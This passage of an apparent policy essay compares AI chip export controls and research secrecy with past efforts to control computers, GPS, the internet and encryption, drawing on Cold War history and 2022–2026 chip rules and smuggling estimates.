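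The US government may try to make the secret last by controlling the research. Soghoian relays a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had already halted the AI companies' work on cryptography and had proposed rules for resuming it, including security clearances and a right to see any findings first. He thinks this is unwise and won't work. Shafi Goldwasser (2026), a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, made a similar argument two days earlier in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She supports telling governments about dangerous findings before publishing them, but doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the matter, but the history supports her view.

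Starting in 1981, the NSA asked American researchers to submit their cryptography papers for voluntary review before publication. The arrangement did not cover Biham and Shamir in Israel or Matsui in Japan, who published the two most important codebreaking methods of the following years. A halt at Anthropic and OpenAI would likewise leave Chinese laboratories free to look for weaknesses, and it would slow the people best placed to find the remaining ones first and warn everyone else.

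## Computer export controls and the controls on AI chips

The difficulty of getting fissile material slowed states that wanted a nuclear bomb far more than secrecy did. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. It had similar controls on computers during the Cold War and for about a decade afterwards. By the end of the 1990s, buyers could get around these controls, mainly by connecting cheap computers together. The AI chip controls are harder to get around because so few companies can make the chips, but China has found other ways to get computing power.

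### Early computers and the Soviet copy of IBM's

Secrecy about Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1944, did little to slow the spread of computers. Britain had ten by the end of the war. The government then dismantled most of them and forbade the staff to talk about them. Tommy Flowers, the engineer who designed Colossus, later asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine. The bank refused because it doubted that the machine could work, and he couldn't say that he had already built several.

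The US Army, by contrast, showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946. That summer the University of Pennsylvania taught a course on computer design to about 30 engineers and scientists, and one of them, Maurice Wilkes, had a working machine in Cambridge by 1949. The first commercial computers arrived in early 1951, about five years after ENIAC's unveiling and seven after Colossus. The British firm Ferranti delivered one in February, and the US Census Bureau accepted the first UNIVAC in March. Military money helped the technology spread. The Air Force's air-defense network, SAGE, pioneered a new kind of memory that, according to the National Research Council, spread rapidly through the young computer industry.

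The Soviet Union was only about six years behind at first. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev had a small computer running by 1951, and his next machine, finished in Moscow in 1952, was the fastest in Europe. But Soviet industry built only one, and the lag grew as computers became a mass product.

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs, and it began deliveries in 1965. The Soviet government reorganized its computer industry in 1964 and chose to copy IBM's design, partly because, as the CIA noted, it hoped to run IBM's programs. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists wanted to build on Soviet designs instead. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) described the resulting copies, called the ES series or Ryad, as effectively reverse engineering of the System/360. The first ES machines reached customers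 around 1972, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries, when IBM was already selling its next generation.

The Soviet Union and its allies built only 10–15% of the ES computers they had planned for 1971 to 1975, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). By 1985 the agency thought the Soviets had little prospect of catching up with the United States. According to its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the American lead ranged from at least three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage.

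Western export controls can explain only part of the Soviet lag in computing. The Soviet Union had the basic design and could legally see most of what IBM published, but it had neglected the supporting industries for years. The Soviet bloc was itself responsible for its poor card readers and printers. Copying may also have kept the country behind IBM, since each ES generation could begin only after IBM had produced a design to copy.

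### Why the limits on computer exports kept rising

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that kept lists of goods its members agreed not to sell to communist countries. Any member could block an exception. From 1991 the committee decided which computers were too powerful to sell to those countries using a score called composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

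Exporters calculated the score by taking the speed of each processor, reducing it if the processor handled short numbers, and adding the results together, with some given less weight. Where processors shared memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%. A 500-megahertz Pentium III, an ordinary PC processor in 1999, scored about 1,170 Mtops. A server with eight of them scored 1,170 × (1 + 7 × 0.75), or about 7,300.

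In the early 1990s, American rules treated any machine above 195 Mtops as a supercomputer, and in 1994 the government raised that threshold to 1,500. CoCom dissolved the same year, and its successor gave members no veto over each other's sales. The United States then sorted countries into four groups. China, Russia, India and about 50 others were in the third, where exporters needed a license to sell computers above a certain performance level. The government raised the limit for civilian buyers in that group five times in just over six years.

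| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials had little choice, because ordinary computers kept passing the limits. Apple's Power Mac G4, launched in 1999, scored more than 2,000 Mtops, the level at which Congress required companies to notify the government before exporting to the third group. Apple ran a television advertisement showing the computer surrounded by tanks. The eight-processor server in the example would have needed a license under the 1995 limit, even though several companies sold such servers to banks and websites.

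Raising the limits did not stop buyers from connecting many permitted computers. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker at NASA linked 16 ordinary PC processors with standard network equipment and free software. Other laboratories copied the idea, and by late 2004 clusters made up more than half of the world's 500 fastest computers. A government could not stop this without controlling personal computers, which companies sold by the million each month. India had already shown that a determined state could manage without American supercomputers. After the United States declined to sell it a top Cray machine in the late 1980s, India built a parallel computer from British-made processors by 1991.

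Some sales broke the rules. In the mid-1990s an IBM subsidiary sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in 1998 it pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress's auditors concluded in December 2000 that the whole system of controls was ineffective, partly because Mtops no longer measured what a computer could do.

The controls delayed the spread of the fastest machines, but so did price. In June 1997 ASCI Red, an American government computer for simulating nuclear weapons, became the first to pass a trillion calculations per second on the standard test. Eight years later that speed was too slow to rank among the world's 500 fastest computers. In 2013, 16 years after the record, a $1,000 gaming card had a higher peak speed. That is a long time for such speed to reach the public, but a country didn't need the fastest machine to design nuclear weapons. American designers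 had developed most of their warheads on computers weaker than a 1990s PC.

### The rules on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. The main score, total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed an export license. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800.

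Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast at calculation as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so it fell outside the rule. The Bureau closed that gap a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by dropping the test for data exchange. The new limit also caught the RTX 4090, a gaming card that sold for $1,600, just as computer export limits had caught ordinary products in the Pentium era. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version of the card for China that scored just under the limit of 4,800.

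The policy then loosened and tightened several times. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had required licenses for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, but it reversed that decision in July. China then restricted H20 imports. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) went further, replacing a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The change mainly benefited the H200, an H100 with more memory. According to the Federal Register, exporters may ship China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as they sell for use in the United States, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users.

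The looser rules could have greatly increased China's AI computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In April, Epoch AI was still uncertain how much the rules would raise legal shipments.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which was usually legal until recently because the controls applied to physical shipments. The Bureau restricted this in two steps in 2026. In May it confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement dates from 2023 but had become unclear. In November the Bureau issued a rule on remote access, which requires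 exporters to get a license if they know that a data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that work together count as one, so an operator cannot get under the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. This deals with the tactic that defeated the computer controls. A company limited to 760 H100s would need about five months for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model released in December 2024.

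The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the commerce secretary saw a higher than normal risk that chips would be diverted to other countries. American companies operating there are mostly exempt. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so American export law on AI now mainly restricts chips. Companies can comment on the rule until January 2027, but it is already in force.

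### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s reached China illegally through 2025. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and journalists allege went missing, then corrects for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, a figure based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

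Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed much of it on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. No court has settled either case, and some of the missing chips may not be in China.

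Trade statistics suggest that smuggling grew in 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone, and think that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At the H100's power consumption, that would be about a million chips. The shipments are probably AI servers, because their average price was $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. But the trade categories also include ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its larger estimate. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used documents to trace only 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China, worth $13.4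 million in total.

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up only 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's. The November rule may have reduced smuggling. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They also point out a remaining gap in the controls, which still let Chinese companies build data centers in the United States and use them from China.

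### What China can make itself

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output will be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the calculating speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

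The shortage is mainly of memory. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so designers place stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, next to the processor. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of it, and Chinese production is just beginning. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Many of the processors in its best chip of 2025 also came from abroad, from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to use only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

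Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output, even with ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese-made memory. By then, the weakness of each Huawei chip will matter more. TSMC can pack about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC, its Chinese counterpart, because export controls stop SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

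The forecast may be too pessimistic about what Chinese chips can do in practice. Huawei connects 384 of its chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72, and Huawei is most competitive when a job depends on the whole system. If the Ascend 950 costs $20,000, it may match Nvidia's chip on memory speed per dollar, and memory speed is the limiting factor in much everyday use of AI. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years.

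Some Chinese companies have switched to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models for users and have started to train new ones. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If the chips matched the average Huawei chip of 2026, together they would equal about 29,000 H100s. That is plenty to train a large model, but the biggest American clusters contain far more.

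### Who has the computing power

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% as much as the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. (Its name is a coincidence.)

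Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone has about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022. Three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than the others do. These companies rent out much of their capacity, so the figures show who controls access to the chips, not who trains models on them.

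The national shares of computing power allow a rough estimate of how much the chip shortage slows China. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Training compute for frontier models has been growing fivefold a year, and better algorithms have made it about 2.5 times as effective each year, so effective compute grows about 12.5-fold a year. At that rate, if each country puts the same share of its computing power into its best model, a sevenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about nine months. This is close to the longer estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

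So the chip controls probably account for less than nine months of China's lag. American companies also have far more revenue, and would have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without controls. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the frontier moves. If training budgets stopped growing and progress came only from cheaper chips and better algorithms, the same sevenfold disadvantage would amount to a lag of about a year and a half.

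### How far better algorithms can replace chips

People who argue that the controls don't work usually cite DeepSeek-V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or slightly lower ability. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. Llama 3.1's took 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many, on better chips.

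The comparison with Meta somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. It counts only the final run, not the experiments that led to it, some people doubt the published figure, and Meta was not the most efficient American developer. DeepSeek also bought its H800s legally, so its model is evidence about the 2022 rule, which had a loophole, more than about the stricter rules that followed. The model does show that a developer with a few thousand chips could get close to the best public models of late 2024.

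Whether this can continue depends on the kind of algorithm that drives progress. Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into two groups. Some help at any scale, such as layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Others help little or do harm in small models and are useful only in large ones. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is in the second group because older designs are more efficient when the model is small. Sanderson and colleagues measure each improvement by how much more compute a developer would need to get the same result without it.

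The transformer was worth as much as a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute. Mixture of experts, which DeepSeek relied on and which also works best at scale, was worth about a sevenfold increase. It divides a model into many specialized parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. When the team trained small models, three improvements that work at any scale were together worth a 3.5-fold increase. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, team member Josephson (2025) guesses that improvements that, like the transformer, work best at scale have provided about 99% of the total gain. He concludes that export controls will slow China's progress by making such breakthroughs harder to find and test, but won't stop it.

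This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The test model had 165 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured only how well it predicted text. The team did not test reinforcement learning or methods that use more compute on each answer, which have driven much of the progress since. Tom Davidson, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, objects that researchers can often identify a good idea in a smaller experiment and extrapolate. Josephson answers that even these smaller experiments use dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than independent researchers can get.

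That answer explains why a university might struggle, but it does little to support export controls, because China has roughly two million H100-equivalents, enough for thousands of experiments with several hundred chips each. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how large their final models can be. It probably doesn't stop them from finding the next important idea, especially once somebody else has published it.

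Chinese developers complain about chips more than anything else. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese experts as more cautious than the headlines. Around the same time, in early 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. These companies have an interest in looser controls, so they might exaggerate. But Lin's explanation fits Kimi K3, which needs more compute than American models to produce its answers.

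### Why chips are easier to control than computers were

| | Computers in the 1990s | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many makers of processors and fast machines in several countries | One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading chip |
| Obsolescence | The American limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in about six years | The computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year |
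| Substitutes | Clusters of ordinary PCs | Weaker Chinese chips, smuggling, rented chips abroad, better algorithms |

The biggest difference is the number of suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes how the world's AI hardware depends on TSMC, which in turn depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A few friendly governments can therefore enforce a control that in the 1990s would have needed the agreement of every electronics exporter. This concentration is also a danger, since a war over Taiwan would cut off chip supplies to American companies as well as Chinese ones.

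Fast obsolescence made the computer controls ineffective because governments were trying to deny rivals a fixed ability, such as simulating a warhead, and ordinary shops came to sell computers that could do it. Any fixed AI ability will also become widely available, as Toner argues, and chip controls can only delay this. But obsolescence can help a government that wants to stay ahead. The chips that smugglers delivered in 2024 are already two generations old, and Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of new chips is growing so quickly that a rival has to keep buying just to hold its share.

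This works only if the limit stays fixed while the leaders' chips improve. The US government kept the 4,800 limit for more than three years, then agreed to consider licenses for the H200, which scores more than three times as high. Commercial pressure explains why the government loosened the controls this time and in earlier cases. In the 1990s American computer makers argued that foreign competitors would take the sales they lost. Nvidia makes the same argument about Huawei, but with less justification, because Huawei cannot meet demand even within China.

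Linking weaker machines together worked in the 1990s because weaker machines were plentiful. Chinese engineers now link Ascend chips just as well, but every Ascend chip needs memory that China cannot yet make in quantity. China's other options are renting chips, which the November rule restricts, and smuggling them, which depends on a few large buyers whom investigators can find. Better algorithms can also substitute for chips, and no government can block them at a border, but American developers benefit from them too. The chip controls will therefore probably weaken only slowly until Chinese memory makers catch up or SMIC gets better machines, and Epoch AI expects neither to close the gap with Nvidia before 2030.

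## How GPS, the internet and encryption were opened to the public

The chip controls target a rival state and affect ordinary buyers mostly as a side effect. With GPS, the internet and encryption software, the US government also decided what the public could have, and much of the delay in public use came from waiting for its permission. The government gave permission in stages, often after users had already found a way around the restriction.

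### Civilian GPS before the Korean airliner

Popular accounts trace civilian GPS to September 1, 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet military sites, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, the White House promised to let civilian aircraft use GPS once it was ready, which it expected to happen in 1988.

Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, argues that this promise changed almost nothing in the program. The deputy secretary of defense had asked in April 1973 for a design that considered civilian needs, and the Defense Department approved GPS that December. Bradford Parkinson, the Air Force colonel who ran the program, told The War Horse that he promised to publish everything a company would need to build a receiver, and did so before the first satellite went up in February 1978. The department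 announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. But the White House statement made civilian access harder to withdraw, because officials kept citing it in later disputes between the military and civilian agencies.

Surveyors were the first large group of GPS buyers because they could wait until enough satellites were overhead. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Southwest Economy* (2002), the first commercial product appeared in 1984, cost $150,000 and took two people to operate. Ten years later, a handheld receiver cost less than $150.

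GPS took six years to reach the public, counting from the first satellite to the first commercial receiver, or almost 16, counting to December 1993, when the government declared the civilian service operational. Most of that time went into getting satellites into orbit. The Pentagon cut the budget in 1979, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 delayed launches by two years. The Air Force did not declare the system fully ready for military use until July 1995, 19 months after the civilian service was declared operational.

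### Selective availability

Civilians could use GPS from the start, but for ten years the government deliberately made their signal less accurate. The designers had planned a coded military signal accurate to about 10 meters and an open one accurate to about 100. Tests in the 1970s showed that the open signal was nearly as accurate as the military one. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the Joint Chiefs of Staff then recommended limiting civilians to 300 to 500 meters. The Defense Department chose 500, then changed the limit to 100 in June 1983, two months before the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. The department enforced the limit with a feature called selective availability, which it switched on in March 1990.

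Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. With signals from four satellites, the receiver can work out where it is. Selective availability kept changing the satellites' clocks by small amounts and could also falsify their reported positions. Radio waves travel about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so shifting a clock by 100 billionths of a second makes the distance wrong by 30 meters. Military receivers had a key that removed the errors.

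Civilians soon found a way to remove the deliberate errors in the GPS signal without the military's key. An operator sets up a station with a receiver at a precisely surveyed point. The true distance to each satellite can be calculated from this position, so if a satellite appears 30 meters too far away, the station broadcasts an instruction to subtract 30 meters from its distance. Every receiver in the area can apply the same correction, because the false clock signal affects them all equally. The station has to keep sending new corrections as the error changes. This method, called differential GPS, also removes some natural errors, such as those caused by delays in the atmosphere.

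Two parts of the US government adopted the method themselves. The Coast Guard built a network of correction stations for ships, and the Transportation Department began developing a system to broadcast corrections for aircraft from satellites. Weeden points out that one federal agency was in effect paying to undo another's work.

| Service | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civilian signal with selective availability, 1990–2000 | 100 meters |
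| Civilian signal after May 1, 2000 | 10–20 meters or better |
| Military signal, official specification | 16 meters |
| Civilian signal with Coast Guard corrections | 1–3 meters |

These figures come from the National Research Council and the government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), and their definitions differ slightly. About 95% of horizontal readings fell within the 100-meter limit, while half of all readings fell within the military's 16 meters, which included height. Still, a fishing boat near an American harbor could find its position more precisely than the military specification required.

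### Why the Pentagon gave it up

The US military turned off selective availability, the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, during the Gulf War, the first war in which GPS mattered. It had too few military receivers when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, so it bought more than 10,000 commercial ones, and nearly 90% of the receivers used in the war were commercial. Leaving the error on would have misled American soldiers more than Iraqi ones. The military turned it off again at the start of operations in Haiti in 1994.

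*The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost et al., 1995), a RAND study for the White House, found no compelling reason either to keep selective availability on in peacetime or to turn it off. The errors it added made little difference to the missiles that worried people most. GPS could improve the overall accuracy of a Scud by 20–25%, but a Scud was so inaccurate that this hardly mattered, and most of the gain was available even with the errors on. An enemy who wanted precision for a cruise missile could use differential corrections, perhaps within 12 to 18 months. The study recommended keeping the option of using selective availability until the military had another way to deny GPS to an enemy.

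President Clinton adopted roughly this plan in March 1996. He promised to end selective availability within ten years, giving the Pentagon time to develop ways of blocking GPS in one region without disturbing it elsewhere. The Pentagon finished early. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said that his department had started the final review in December 1998 and waited only for proof that regional blocking worked. The errors ended a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on May 2, 2000. In the first few hours, a test receiver recorded a typical horizontal error of 2.8 meters, according to the government's *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*.

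Reporters at the briefing suspected other motives. The United States wanted other countries' support at a conference on radio frequencies that was due to begin a week later, and Europe had just started its own satellite system. The officials denied that either had driven the decision. The dates Money gives support this denial to some extent, since the Pentagon review began before the European program did. Commerce probably mattered more. By then GPS had more than four million users and a market of $8 billion, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). Selective availability was a burden to all those users but hindered very few enemies.

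### Rival satellite systems

| System | Start of program | First satellite | Global service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS (United States) | 1973 | 1978 | 1995 |
| GLONASS (Soviet Union, then Russia) | 1976 | 1982 | 1995, lost soon afterwards, restored in 2011 |
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | 2000 | 2020 |
| Galileo (European Union) | 1999 | 2005 | Initial service in 2016, complete in 2024 |

GLONASS reached full operation in December 1995, five months after GPS, according to GPS World's *GNSS constellations create four strong winds*. But Russia could not afford to replace its satellites, and Inside GNSS's *About GLONASS* says that only seven were working by 2001. The rival lag was therefore five months, or 16 years if a system that soon fell apart doesn't count. BeiDou was built in three stages and provided global coverage only with the last, in 2020, according to China Daily (2022). Galileo's completion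 date depends on the definition of completeness. GPS World uses 2020, but ESA's *The 30-year journey of European satellite navigation* (2025) says that the system did not have all the satellites in its design until 2024.

Free access to GPS probably lengthened these lags. Pace and colleagues thought a competitor was unlikely as long as the American signal was free and reliable, and some American officials hoped that a good free signal would leave the world dependent on a system they controlled. This reasoning was commercially sound, and nobody has made much money by competing with GPS. But Europe and China wanted a system that the United States could not switch off. European governments had earlier asked to take part in running GPS, and the United States had refused. Later American attempts to talk them out of Galileo only strengthened their support for it.

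The European Union planned to broadcast Galileo's protected signal on the same frequencies as a new American military signal, so that the United States could not jam one without jamming the other. In 2004 the two sides agreed to separate these signals and make their civilian signals work together. In its GPS policy that year, the Bush administration stopped assuming that the United States could control satellite navigation worldwide. Most smartphones now use several satellite navigation systems at once.

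Dependence on open signals created a vulnerability that nobody had planned for. The civilian signals of all four satellite navigation systems now sit close together in frequency and most lack protection against forgery, so a single cheap transmitter can disrupt them. Weeden reports that false signals were affecting more than 1,500 airline flights a day in 2024, mostly near war zones.

### The internet's published rules and closed backbone

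The internet's designers published nearly everything, so it had no equivalent of GPS's coded military signal. The managers of its predecessor, the ARPANET, mainly wanted researchers to share expensive computers, though many accounts, including the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's, trace the network to the military's need for one that could survive a nuclear attack. That need was the purpose of Baran's work at RAND. The ARPANET connected its first four sites in late 1969. In April of that year, a graduate student, Steve Crocker, had started a series of memos called Requests for Comments, in which engineers worked out the network's rules. Anyone could have a copy, and engineers still publish internet standards in the same series.

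Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the basic design of the internet's standard protocol in 1974, nine years before the ARPANET adopted it. The Defense Department then paid researchers at Berkeley to build the protocol into a version of the Unix operating system that universities could get cheaply. Rival states and companies could use the published design to build their own networks, and some did.

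Knowing the rules was not enough to get connected, however, because the Defense Department admitted only its own contractors and a few other approved sites. As a result, only about 15 American computer science departments were on the ARPANET by 1979. The military moved to a separate network in 1983. In 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American university research, opened a backbone called NSFNET to connect universities nationwide.

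NSF allowed only research and education on the backbone. A company's scientists could use it to work with a university, but its sales department could not use it to invoice customers. NSF did let the regional networks that fed into the backbone take commercial customers, and its managers expected the ban on commercial traffic on the backbone to encourage companies to build their own long-distance networks.

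Companies did so quickly. PSINet and UUNET were selling connections by 1990, and in 1991 they and a third network set up an exchange to pass customers' traffic between their networks without using the government's lines. Meanwhile the organization that ran NSF's backbone, founded with help from IBM and the phone company MCI, began selling commercial access over the same equipment. Its competitors complained to Congress that it was profiting from a public subsidy. In 1992 Congress changed the law so that NSF could support networks that also carried commercial traffic. NSF shut the backbone down in April 1995, because universities could by then buy connections from private companies.

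The public lag was about 20 years from the first ARPANET connections to the first companies selling access, and 26 to the end of the backbone. The need for permission explains only part of this lag, because few people in the 1970s had a computer to connect, and there was not much to do online before the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee, at the European physics laboratory CERN, released the Web's software in 1991, and CERN gave up its rights to it in April 1993. Around the same time, the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some users of Gopher, a competing system that was then more popular, and many developers abandoned it. Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, also came out in 1993. The number of computers on the internet grew from about 300,000 in late 1990 to more than six million by mid-1995.

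Closed networks failed to keep up with the internet, though some spread faster at first. Haddad describes in *Funding the future* how France gave many households a free terminal for its Minitel network in the early 1980s. By the end of that decade, millions of French people could bank, shop and buy train tickets online, which hardly anyone could do on the internet. America Online and CompuServe also signed up millions of subscribers. But only the owners could decide what these networks offered, whereas anyone could add a service to the internet without permission.

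Foreign countries also needed permission to connect. China had been able to read the protocols for years, and its researchers could exchange email with foreign universities from the late 1980s, but the country got a full connection only in April 1994, after NSF accepted its request. American companies had begun buying access a few years earlier, and the backbone closed about a year later.

### Encryption as a weapon

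The US government did not own encryption software, and Americans could legally use encryption of any strength inside the country. But the government listed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so companies needed a State Department license to export it. The NSA advised on the licenses and had an interest in the outcome because its work depended on reading foreign messages.

In 1992 software companies and the NSA agreed that companies could export mass-market programs with little delay if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, recovered a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, mostly with idle computers at his institute. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group,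 built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key, the length Netscape offered to Americans, would have taken the same machine more than a hundred billion billion years.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had already shown that export rules did little to stop free software from spreading abroad. He released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, in June 1991 because he feared that Congress would soon require companies to give the government readable copies of messages. Other people posted it online, and copies reached other countries within days. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether to charge Zimmermann with illegal export before dropping the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's entire source code as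 a book, because the rules did not cover printed books. In 1997 European volunteers scanned thousands of printed pages to reconstruct a later version legally.

Copies of PGP spread almost immediately, but few people used it. In an experiment published in 1999, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP. Only four managed it, and three accidentally sent the secret without encrypting it. This suggests that export controls achieved more than the spread of PGP implies. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, which outside the United States was the 40-bit version, although the controls did not stop anyone who badly wanted strong encryption. Many Americans also used the 40-bit version because it was easier to get.

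The government tried to replace the controls before it gave them up. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have given telephones strong encryption while government agencies held spare copies of the keys. Few people wanted a phone whose calls the government could decrypt, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access.

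In November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export consumer products with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries. It also let programmers post source code online if they told the government where it was.

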